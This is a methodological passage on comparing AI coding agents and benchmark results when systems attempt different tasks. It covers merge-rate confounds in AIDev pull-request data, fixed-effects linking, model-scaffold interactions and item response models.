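Stratification is most useful when systems share almost no tasks, as with coding agents in everyday use. Users decide which agent gets which job, and rarely give the same job to two. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone with authority over the repository merges or closes. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, records these outcomes, and many comparisons are based on it.

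*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 of these pull requests from five agents. Acceptance rates ranged from 84.0% for chores (routine maintenance) to 55.4% for performance improvements, so an agent that mostly got chores would look good. The mix of tasks differed between agents. For example, 42% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests were bug fixes, while 53% of Claude Code's were new features.

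OpenAI's Codex led Cognition's agent Devin by 77.9% to 61.6% overall but trailed it by 59.6% to 64.7% on pull requests that add or change tests. This reversal is weak evidence that Devin is better at tests, because the sample is small. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted only 117 such pull requests from Devin in the larger set from which Pinna and colleagues drew theirs. Even if all 117 had passed the filters, the standard error on Devin's rate alone would be 4.4 points, nearly as large as the 5.1-point gap between the two agents. Claude Code had the highest rate of any agent on documentation, but its 92.3% works out to 12 of 13 pull requests.

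Pinna and colleagues ran 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within task types, and 6 survived a Bonferroni correction. Five of the six concerned bug fixes, and none concerned tests. The largest was Codex's lead over Devin on bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%. (The abstract names Cursor as the best at fixes with 80.4%, which contradicts the paper's own figure for Codex.)

Task type explains very little of the overall ranking. Rahman and colleagues give counts and acceptance rates by type for nearly all of the 33,596 pull requests in the larger set. Using these figures to reweight every agent to the same mix of types changes each agent's overall rate by less than half a percentage point, leaving Codex at about 83% and Copilot at about 43%. The agents' mixes differ, but most consist mainly of features and fixes, and each agent's acceptance rates on those two types are fairly close.

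### The filter can decide which agent comes last

Codex has the highest raw merge rate in four studies that draw on AIDev, but the order of the other agents depends on which pull requests each study counts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used only closed pull requests in popular Python repositories. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, November 2026) used a larger AIDev release, with 71,677 pull requests running to October 2025.

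| | Rahman and colleagues: nearly all, to July 2025 | Pinna and colleagues: closed and discussed | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: closed, Python | Yu, Liu and Zhang: all, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 78% | 90% | 83% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 72% | 76% | 65% |
| Devin | 54% | 62% | 38% | 55% |
| Copilot | 43% | 68% | 69% | 51% |

Copilot is last in two columns and Devin in the other two, partly because two of the studies count still-open pull requests as failures. This lowers Copilot's score, since it often opens a draft before the work is finished. The November study also covers Google's Jules, at 58%.

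Another reason is that Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator, to make sure somebody had evaluated the work. But Rahman and colleagues found that 98% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments at all. All the filters together kept 9% of Codex's pull requests and 47% of Devin's. People may comment on a change because something is wrong with it, so this filter can select an agent's worse work. On tests, Codex leads Devin by 84% to 50% before filtering, and Devin leads only in the filtered set. Devin's apparent strength on tests may therefore be mostly a result of the filter.

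### A gap that reversed and then mostly vanished

Agents also work in different repositories, and some repositories merge almost every pull request. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It examines whether agents' pull requests do better when a person has helped, and it treats a co-author line in the commit message as a sign of help. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request contains one or more.) Across 33,596 pull requests, 53.8% of those with a co-author line were merged, compared with 79.8% of those without, a gap of −26.0 percentage points.

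Within agents, the gap mostly reversed. It was +41.2 points for Copilot and +33.5 for Devin, and small and uncertain for the other three. The pooled figure showed Simpson's paradox because Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and almost never used the line. An analyst who stopped at the within-agent results would have concluded that human help matters a great deal for Copilot and Devin.

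Comparing pull requests by the same agent in the same repository cut Devin's gap to +1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Copilot's gap was still +36.2 points. But most of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author had a single commit, and many were unfinished drafts. Adjusting for the number of commits reduced its gap to +24.4 points, and including only pull requests with several commits reduced it to +4.8. That last comparison had 38 pull requests without a co-author and could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, so it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

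The November study repeated the analysis on the larger release. Because that release overlaps with the older one, this was not an independent test. The pooled gap was −21.8 points. It shrank to −10.0 when each agent had equal weight and became +23.7 with Codex removed, so three defensible mixes of agents gave very different results. Within repositories, Devin's gap was again close to zero, at +2.8 points, and Copilot's fell to −1.1 among pull requests with several commits. The November result is stronger evidence against a large benefit for Copilot than the 38 pull requests were.

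Comparisons between people and agents can also mislead when the two work on different tasks. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Pull requests written with agents changed test code about as often as those written by people (60.1% and 59.4%). Among changes of the same size in the same repository, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher with an agent.

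Accounting for differences between repositories can also change which agent ranks first. In the raw counts of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Codex had 5,451 of 6,057 pull requests merged (90%) and Claude Code had 166 of 219 (76%). A model that gave each repository its own baseline put Claude Code ahead, with estimated merge rates in a typical repository of 84.3% for Claude Code and 73.5% for Codex. That difference was not significant (p = 0.18), so it does not prove that Claude Code is better. The data also contain few direct comparisons between agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that only 8.3% of the repositories in a similar dataset had received pull requests from more than one agent.

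### Differences that nobody recorded

Stratification removes only the differences that the strata capture. In AIDev, a corrected typo and a week's work on a rare crash both count as a "fix". If users tend to give one agent the harder fixes, its rate within that stratum will be too low, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. The November study lists task difficulty, the developer's expertise and the quality of the initial code among the things it could not measure.

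The people involved seem to matter at least as much as the type of task. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno et al., 2026) examined 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the dominant factor in whether a pull request was merged. Russo adjusted for the size, type and date of each change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language and activity. Depending on the outcome, these factors explained 27% to 45% of the variation between repositories, leaving more than half unexplained. Russo also found that 58% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened, so a merge is often weak evidence that anyone examined the code closely.

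A rough calculation shows which gaps could plausibly come from hidden differences in task difficulty. Suppose that reviewers merge 90% of easy fixes and 40% of hard ones, whichever agent wrote them. For Codex to have a merge rate of 83.0% and Devin 45.6%, easy fixes would have to make up 86% of Codex's work and 11% of Devin's. Users are unlikely to have divided easy and hard fixes that unevenly between the agents, though differences between repositories could account for part of the gap. A five-point gap, like the one on tests, would need only a ten-point difference in the share of easy tasks.

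## Estimate system, scaffold and task effects together

Sorting tasks into types adjusts for difficulty only roughly, because a type can include both easy and hard tasks. If systems have attempted some of the same tasks, an analyst can estimate an effect for every task and every system at once. The analyst can then compare even two systems that share no tasks, as long as other systems link them through shared tasks.

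### How a chain of shared tasks works

The standard tool is the two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

$$y_{ij} = a_i + t_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the score of system *i* on task *j*, *a* is the system effect, and *t* is the task effect, which is higher for easier tasks. The error *e* is everything else, such as luck or how well the system happens to suit that one task. "Fixed effects" means that the analyst estimates a separate number for each system and task, without assuming anything about how those numbers are distributed. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the effects that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Raising all the system effects by 0.1 and lowering all the task effects by 0.1 would leave every predicted score the same, so the analyst sets one effect to zero and measures the others relative to it.

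Suppose systems X, Y and Z have these scores.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Raw mean | Fitted system effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 | | 0.70 | 0 |
| Y | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Z | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The raw means rank X first, then Y, then Z. But Y beat X by 0.10 on task 2, and Z beat Y by 0.10 on task 3. The fitted effects therefore rank Z first, then Y, then X, each 0.10 apart. X had the best raw mean because it attempted the easiest tasks: the fitted task effects are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. X and Z have no task in common, so the comparison between them runs through Y:

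$$a_Z - a_X = (0.50 - 0.40) + (0.70 - 0.60) = 0.20$$

X's 0.80 on task 1 does not affect its fitted effect, because no other system attempted that task. The score only determines how easy the task appears. A developer can therefore raise a system's raw mean, but not its fitted effect, by running it on easy tasks that no other system has attempted.

### How an error passes down the chain

Suppose Y had scored 0.40 on task 2 instead of 0.70. Y's effect would drop to −0.20 and Z's to −0.10, putting X first, Z second and Y last. Z's effect would fall by 0.30 and Z would lose first place, even though no score changed on the only task it attempted. Any error in the estimated difference between X and Y carries over in full to the comparison between X and every system linked to it only through Y.

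Such errors can easily arise. If each score in the original table is the share of ten attempts that succeeded, the standard error of Z's 0.20 lead over X is about 0.31. This accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not for the possibility that task 2 happens to suit Y or that task 3 happens to suit Z.

More shared tasks make a link more reliable. If every score has the same error variance σ², and link *l* of a chain consists of *n* shared tasks, then the variance of the difference between the systems at the two ends is

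$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{l} \frac{1}{n_l}$$

For a chain of three links with 100, 100 and 2 shared tasks, the sum of the reciprocals is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.50, so the two-task link accounts for 96% of the variance. Adding tasks to the other two links would not be worth the money, because it could reduce the variance by at most 4%.

A second route between the same systems helps more, because it also tests the first. The fitted effects predict that X would score 0.30 on task 3. Suppose someone runs X on it and gets 0.50, level with Z. The direct comparison then puts Z's lead at zero, while the chain through Y still puts it at 0.20. Least squares gives the direct comparison three quarters of the weight, so the combined estimate of Z's lead is 0.05. If the two routes disagree by more than chance can explain, the effects aren't simply additive. The original table had no second route and had five scores for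 five free effects, so the formula would have fit perfectly even if it were wrong.

### Connected tables and thin links

Labour economists have used this formula since Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, applied it to over a million French workers and more than 500,000 employers. Workers correspond to systems and firms to tasks. A worker may be well paid because they would earn well anywhere or because their firm pays everybody well, just as a high score may come from a strong system or an easy task. Workers who change jobs link the firms.

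The effects are comparable only if the table is connected, meaning that a chain of shared tasks links any two systems. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, describe a simple way to check, which carries over directly to a score table:

1. Pick any system and mark every task it attempted.
2. Mark every other system that attempted one of those tasks.
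3. Mark the tasks that those systems attempted, and continue until there is nothing new to mark.

Any system still unmarked belongs to a separate group. In the example, the procedure goes from X to tasks 1 and 2, then to Y, task 3 and Z. Without Y's score on task 2, it would stop after tasks 1 and 2, and more results within each group would not show how X compares with Y and Z. Some statistics programs drop a redundant term in this situation and print estimates anyway, so the check should come first.

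A table can pass this check even if removing one system would disconnect it. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024) calls a link a "bridge" if removing it splits the network. In wage data from the Veneto region of Italy, about 22% of the links between firms were bridges, and roughly 44% of the firm effects depended on one. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten, 2018) applies a stricter test and keeps only firms that stay connected after any single worker is removed. The equivalent for a score table is to delete each system in turn and repeat the check on the rest. The example fails this test because deleting Y leaves no path from X to Z.

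### Limited-mobility bias

Thin links also distort the overall picture. If the assumptions hold, each estimated effect is right on average, but its square is not:

$$E[\hat a^2] = a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat a)$$

The estimates therefore vary more than the true effects. Economists call this limited-mobility bias because it is worst when few workers move between firms. If ten equally good systems were linked by only a few shared tasks, the fit would still make one look clearly best and another clearly worst. In a real table, the systems with the fewest shared tasks tend to appear at the top and bottom of the ranking because their estimates are the noisiest.

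The bias also affects the apparent match between systems and tasks. An error that makes a system look stronger makes its tasks look harder, because the two effects have to add up to the same score. The best systems can then seem to have taken on the hardest tasks, even if the assignment was random. Bonhomme and colleagues reproduce an experiment on German wages that shows how large this effect can be. The correlation between being a well-paid worker and working at a high-paying firm appeared weak or even negative when the data included only some of the workers, but was clearly positive when it included all of them.

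An analyst can run the same experiment on a score table by deleting some of the shared results at random and refitting. If the spread of the system effects grows noticeably, part of the original spread was probably noise too. Economists also have formulas that subtract the estimated noise from the variance. These correct the spread but do not identify which top-ranked systems were lucky.

Another remedy is to treat the effects as draws from a common distribution, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) recommends this for wages and acknowledges that it biases estimates towards the average. An excellent new AI system will therefore rank too low until it has more results. That seems better than ranking a system first on the basis of three tasks, but the analyst should report which method produced the ranking.

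### What has to be true

The formula assumes that effects add up, so one system's lead over another is the same on every task. Kline tested this on the Italian wages, using pairs of firms that were also linked by another route and had at least two workers moving between them. After allowing for noise, the additive formula accounted for about 84% of the variation in how much pay changed with a move. That is a good result for such a simple formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula suits AI systems, which can be excellent at Python and poor at databases.

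The other assumption, which economists call exogenous mobility, is that whether a result is missing doesn't depend on the error term. The choice of tasks may still depend in any way on the system effects and task effects, so giving the hardest bugs to the strongest system doesn't bias the estimates. The assumption fails when the choice depends on how well a system did compared with what its strength and the task's difficulty would predict. If Z's developer tried twenty tasks and published only the one on which Z did surprisingly well, then Z's 0.50 is partly luck, and the fit will overestimate Z's ability. The same happens if a developer picks tasks that happen to suit the system.

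### Percentage points or log-odds

In the example, the fit predicts that Z would score 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, or 100%, on task 1. If Z's lead were slightly larger, its predicted score would be above 100%, which is impossible. Fitting log-odds instead of raw scores avoids this problem. With the same table, the log-odds fit predicts that Z would score 90% on task 1, and the ranking stays the same.

The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system P scores 95% and system Q scores 90% on an easy task, and system R scores 50% and Q scores 40% on a hard one.

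| | P's lead over Q | R's lead over Q | Who leads, P or R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 | R, by 5 points |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.41 | P, by 0.34 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ in what they assume stays constant from one task to the next, and we can't tell from these four scores which assumption is better. Somebody would have to run P and R on the same task to find out.

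Log-odds are usually safer when scores are near 0% or 100%. In the middle of the range, the two scales mostly agree. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so analysts fit the log-odds version to individual successes and failures. This makes it the ability-and-difficulty formula, the simplest item response model.

### Splitting a system into model and scaffold

For agents, the system effect can be split further:

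$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{model}_m + \text{scaffold}_s - \text{difficulty}_j$$

Estimating separate model and scaffold effects is useful because leaderboards rarely test the same pairing of model and scaffold, but often have models or scaffolds in common, which can link their results. Separating the two effects also requires overlap among the pairings. If a model appears only in one scaffold, and that scaffold appears only with that model, the data can identify only the sum of their effects.

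In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used this formula to combine results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether agents can make software run faster. They left out agents that used several models or didn't disclose which one they used. To test the formula, they hid all the results for some pairings of model and scaffold and predicted which tasks those pairings would solve. They hid only pairings whose model and scaffold each appeared in other pairings that weren't hidden.

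Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for using each task's average success rate alone and 0.949 for a fit that included the hidden results. The figures for Terminal-Bench were similar. So the formula predicts untested pairings well, at least for the question of which tasks they will solve.

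Ge and colleagues also checked whether the model effects measure what they should. The makers of Terminal-Bench had run every model in one scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated abilities from those runs alone and compared them with the model effects from the full Terminal-Bench data, which covered 38 models in 112 model-scaffold pairings. The correlation was 0.974, which they note may partly reflect how few scaffolds each model had, about three on average. The two sets of estimates would also have agreed to some extent in any case, because the Terminus 2 runs made up about a third of the pairings in the full data.

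Their estimates for scaffolds are much less certain. Of the 72 scaffolds in the four-benchmark analysis, 46 occurred only once. Those that occurred once with a strong model tended to get high estimates, which suggests that the analysis attributed some of the model's performance to the scaffold. Claude Code ranked near the bottom. Ge and colleagues traced this to Terminal-Bench, the only one of the four benchmarks with Claude Code results, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. This is a real finding about those runs, but weak evidence for ranking Claude Code below most of its rivals in general.

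The tests also don't show that model and scaffold effects are additive. Ge and colleagues tried other ways of combining the two numbers on SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939, but taking the larger of the two numbers scored 0.937. Because such different formulas score almost the same, the measure provides little evidence about additivity. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even a poor formula can easily predict differences that large. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may not hold as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

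### When a scaffold helps one model and hurts another

Model and scaffold effects interact, and so are not additive, when a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. The best way to find interactions is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which is called a crossed design.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds, in eight scientific fields, and analysed more than 25,000 runs in a test framework called Corral. Differences in the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

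They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' scientific reasoning, but the 1.5% is weak support for that, because a variance share depends on what the experimenters chose to compare. The models differed widely, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were basic loops for calling tools. Two similar models in two very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls for benchmarks to report such breakdowns ("harness" is another word for scaffold), but notes that the variation due to scaffolds depends on which ones are sampled. Kline, writing about wages, similarly advises looking at the size of the effects rather than their shares.

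A small average effect can also hide large effects that cancel out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions, so its average effect on the two models was an increase of one point.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. They measured each interaction as the difference between a pairing's actual score and the score that additivity would predict:

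$$I_{ms} = \bar y_{ms} - \bar y_{m} - \bar y_{s} + \bar y$$

A pairing's difference from expectation is its score minus the model's average over all scaffolds, minus the scaffold's average over all models, plus the overall average. For Kimi K3 in Claude Code, this gives 60.0 − 66.0 − 65.9 + 65.0, or about −7 points. Qwen3.8-27B in the Goose scaffold scored 25.9, which is 24 points below expectation.

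Those were extreme cases, and most pairings came much closer to the additive prediction. When Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, the average score on the remaining tasks was within 0.14 points of what a single shared scaffold achieved. The share of tasks completed perfectly rose more, by about 2.6 points. So an additive formula may be good enough for average scores on a benchmark like this one, as long as somebody checks for pairings that fail outright.

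On harder tasks, the interactions can change the order of leading models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks. These are the results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 (57%) | 31 (49%) | +8 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 (41%) | 34 (54%) | −13 points |
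| DeepSeek Harness | 22 (35%) | 33 (52%) | −17 points |
| PI | 19 (30%) | 38 (60%) | −30 points |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, less than one standard error by a rough unpaired calculation, so it could be luck. The 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI is about three standard errors, so the interaction is hard to dismiss. Li and colleagues' reading of the logs suggests how it could arise. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so one that hangs can block a run permanently, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. OpenHands has a different weakness in that it stops a run after repeated identical errors. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending the same incomplete edit command.

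An analyst can test for interactions by fitting the formula with and without a separate term for each pairing, then checking whether the extra terms improve the fit more than chance would. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, following a preregistered plan, for five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. The scaffold's effect differed significantly between models.

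The scaffold effect depended heavily on how failed runs were treated. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffold was 14 points when crashed runs counted as failures, but 28 points when runs affected by a known software fault were excluded. The fault mostly hit the two more elaborate scaffolds. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the others, so the tools may explain part of the gap.

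Changing the scale from percentage points to log-odds removes some interactions, but not all. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to a scaffold, separately and together. For stronger models, either addition alone raised the success rate from near zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other made little difference. If the effects were additive on either scale, the success rate with both additions would be close to 100% or above it. Perhaps both additions supplied the same missing information, so a model needed only one.

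When interactions are large, a model effect is an average over the scaffolds in the table. Across the four scaffolds above, GPT-6 Astra solved 54% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 41%. These averages are a fair summary for someone who might use any of the four, but they may rank the models wrongly for someone who uses OpenHands. Adding a separate term for each model-scaffold pairing fixes this only for pairings that somebody has run. Suppose Li and colleagues had never run Claude in PI. GPT's score was 11 points higher in PI than in OpenHands, so an additive fit to the other three results for these two models and scaffolds would have predicted 68% for Claude in PI, where it actually scored 30%.

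## Fit an item response model

The simplest item response model is the log-odds formula from the fixed-effects analysis, fitted to individual successes and failures. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, developed these models for school exams. They extended the formula so that some tasks can count for more than others, and worked out when missing answers don't bias the results.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

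Psychometricians call the log-odds formula the one-parameter model, or the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Written as the chance that system *i* solves task *j*, it is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for each task:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

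A task's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A system one unit above a task's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it if *a* is 0.5, 73% if *a* is 1, and 88% if *a* is 2. A task with a discrimination near zero provides almost no information about ability. The question may be ambiguous or the scoring erratic. Doubling every discrimination while halving every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so analysts have to fix the unit, usually by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

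If every system has attempted every task, the Rasch model ranks systems exactly as their raw scores do. The two-parameter model ranks them by the number of tasks solved, with each task weighted in proportion to its discrimination. These weights don't depend on difficulty, so solving a hard task counts no more than solving an easy one that discriminates equally well. Difficulty does affect the ranking when systems have attempted different tasks.

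Discrimination seems to vary a lot in AI benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both item response models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A success was the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. Discriminations differed by a factor of about ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight.

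### How the fit uses only the observed cells

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the abilities and task parameters that make the observed results most probable. With *y* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the quantity to maximize is

$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{observed}} \big[\,y_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\,\big]$$

The calculation goes as follows:

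1. Start with provisional values for every ability, difficulty and discrimination.
2. For each cell that holds a result, calculate *p*. Take log *p* if the system succeeded and log (1 − *p*) if it failed.
3. Add up these logarithms.
4. Adjust the values to raise the total, and repeat until it stops rising.

An empty cell adds nothing to the sum, so the analyst doesn't have to fill it with a guess or a zero. In the Rasch model, the best fit makes each system's expected number of successes on the tasks it attempted equal to its actual number. A system that solved half of a hard set therefore gets a higher ability than one that solved half of an easy set.

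Many programs use a variant called marginal maximum likelihood. They assume that abilities follow a bell curve, average over that curve while estimating the task parameters, and then estimate each system's ability. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* gives the formula for this variant, which again uses only the observed answers.

In one simulation in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026), eight security products faced six types of attack. A third of the product-attack pairs were untested, and some products faced mainly easy attacks. Raw averages ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth, while a two-parameter model recovered the true order in all 20 repetitions. Kang generated the results from the same two-parameter formula, with 500 trials for each tested pair, so the simulation shows only that the model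 works when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful.

An item response model has less to correct when few results are missing. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, the estimated abilities correlated at about 0.986 with the raw averages. The fit was still useful there because some AI models had skipped tasks, such as those with images.

### When the gaps can be ignored

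Leaving out the empty cells is safe under Rubin's conditions. The main condition is that the results are missing at random. This means that which cells are empty may depend on the recorded answers but, given those answers, must not depend on the missing ones.

Adaptive testing meets this condition, although its gaps aren't random in the everyday sense. An adaptive test typically gives a harder task after a success and an easier one after a failure, so strong and weak systems can end up with similar raw scores on very different tasks. But the program chooses each task using only the answers it has already recorded. If two systems have the same first five answers, it chooses their sixth task in the same way, even if one of them would do better on it. The condition holds only if the analyst keeps every answer that influenced the choice of tasks, including those from a warm-up round.

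Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call this internal selection in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*. In external selection, the choice depends on something outside the test, such as a pupil's level of education. Someone testing AI systems might give the hard tasks to recent models, expecting them to be stronger. If the information behind the choice is also related to ability, the fit has to include it. Otherwise, a program that assumes one bell curve of ability for all systems will pull its estimates for old and new models towards the same average, understating both the newer models' lead and the difficulty of their tasks. The usual remedy is to give each group of systems its own average ability. This matters most when the groups share few tasks.

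Time-outs are less clearly ignorable. *GIM* treats its fit's handling of missing cells as an advantage, because time-outs are more common in models that reason longer, and scoring them as zero would lower those models' averages. But a model may well reason longest on the questions it would have got wrong. Leaving those cells out would then overstate its ability, so the fit would need a correction for selection.

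### Two systems with no tasks in common

Suppose system P solves 70% of a set of tasks with difficulty −1, and system Q solves 40% of a set with difficulty +1. Under the Rasch model, their abilities are

$$\theta_P = -1 + \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx -0.15 \qquad\qquad \theta_Q = 1 + \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.59$$

Q leads by about 0.75 despite its lower raw score. The model predicts that Q would solve 83% of P's tasks and P would solve only 24% of Q's.

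The lead depends on the difference in difficulty between the two sets, *D*:

$$\theta_Q - \theta_P = D - 1.25$$

The 1.25 comes from the success rates of P and Q. Here *D* is 2, so Q leads, but P would lead if *D* were below 1.25. We can't estimate *D* from the results of P and Q, so we need results from systems that attempted both sets. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils take different versions of a test. *Can IRT Solve the Missing Data Problem in Test Equating?* points out that the problem would disappear if every pupil took both versions.

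Suppose each set has 100 equally difficult tasks, and the only system tested on both sets is R, which solved 73 of P's tasks and 27 of Q's. This puts *D* at 1.99 and Q's lead at 0.74. Counting only the sampling error in P's and Q's results, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.15 to 1.32. R's results have sampling error too, and including it widens the interval to −0.12 to 1.59, so P could be ahead. If four systems had been tested on both sets, each with the same results as R, the interval would narrow to 0.07 to 1.40.

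If no system links the two sets, a program that assumes the task difficulties in both sets come from the same distribution effectively starts from a *D* of zero, which favours P.

Discrimination can also change the order. If P's tasks had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1, with everything else the same, P's ability would be −1 + 0.85/0.5, or about 0.69, slightly above Q's.

### Few systems and many tasks

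AI score tables usually have many more questions than models, whereas a school exam might have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a table for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, with 48 models and 12,257 questions, and one for Humanity's Last Exam with 19 models and 1,792 questions.

With few systems, there is little evidence about each task. Even in the Rasch model, if *n* systems attempt a task, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√*n*, which is 0.58 with 12 systems and 0.14 with 200. Estimating discrimination as well takes even more data.

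Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks and simulated score tables under three common item response models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check each estimate against them. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation tools:

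- Marginal maximum likelihood, described above.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values, moving step by step from one set to the next.
- Variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is quicker to calculate.
- A pseudo-Siamese network, which uses one neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate task parameters.

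The tools were judged on whether the calculation was feasible and on how well they predicted performance and recovered rankings and task characteristics. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could finish but still give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

By a traditional rule of thumb, a stable two-parameter fit needs at least 200 test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites this rule and reports that a two-parameter fit with 15 models did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme discriminations. The estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1. A Rasch fit to the same data converged and preserved the ranking by raw score. With so few systems, the Rasch model is the safer choice, even if its assumption that all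 items discriminate equally is wrong.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain one reason for the instability. If every system above some ability level passes a task and every system below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. They added priors, which pull estimates away from extreme values, and tested the result by splitting the systems into two halves. They picked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated their discrimination again in the other. Without priors, these tasks kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

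Rankings of systems can be much more stable than estimates for individual tasks, since each system's ability is estimated from many tasks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the pseudo-Siamese network and used it to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 tasks from the results of 12 models. The network ranked the models identically on two separate parts of the test data. Three of the four conventional methods tested did almost as well, with only one of the 66 pairs of models changing order. But the models ranged from the small Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3, so most pairs were easy to rank. Twelve successes or failures are also very little evidence for estimating a task's four parameters.

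Refitting the item response model on different sets of systems shows whether its difficulty estimates depend on which systems were included. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this with 12 systems, leaving out one at a time, and found that the estimates were stable. This is a fairly mild test because any two refits share at least ten systems. Splitting the systems into two halves, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, is more demanding.

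### Clustered abilities and near-copies

Zhou and colleagues added four weak models to eight strong ones so that their tasks would have differences in ability to detect. This produces two clusters, and a task can get a high discrimination by separating them even if it doesn't help rank the strong models. Analysts should therefore plot the estimated abilities. If they form clusters, analysts can refit without the weak models, or with a more flexible curve than the bell curve, and see whether the order of the strong models changes.

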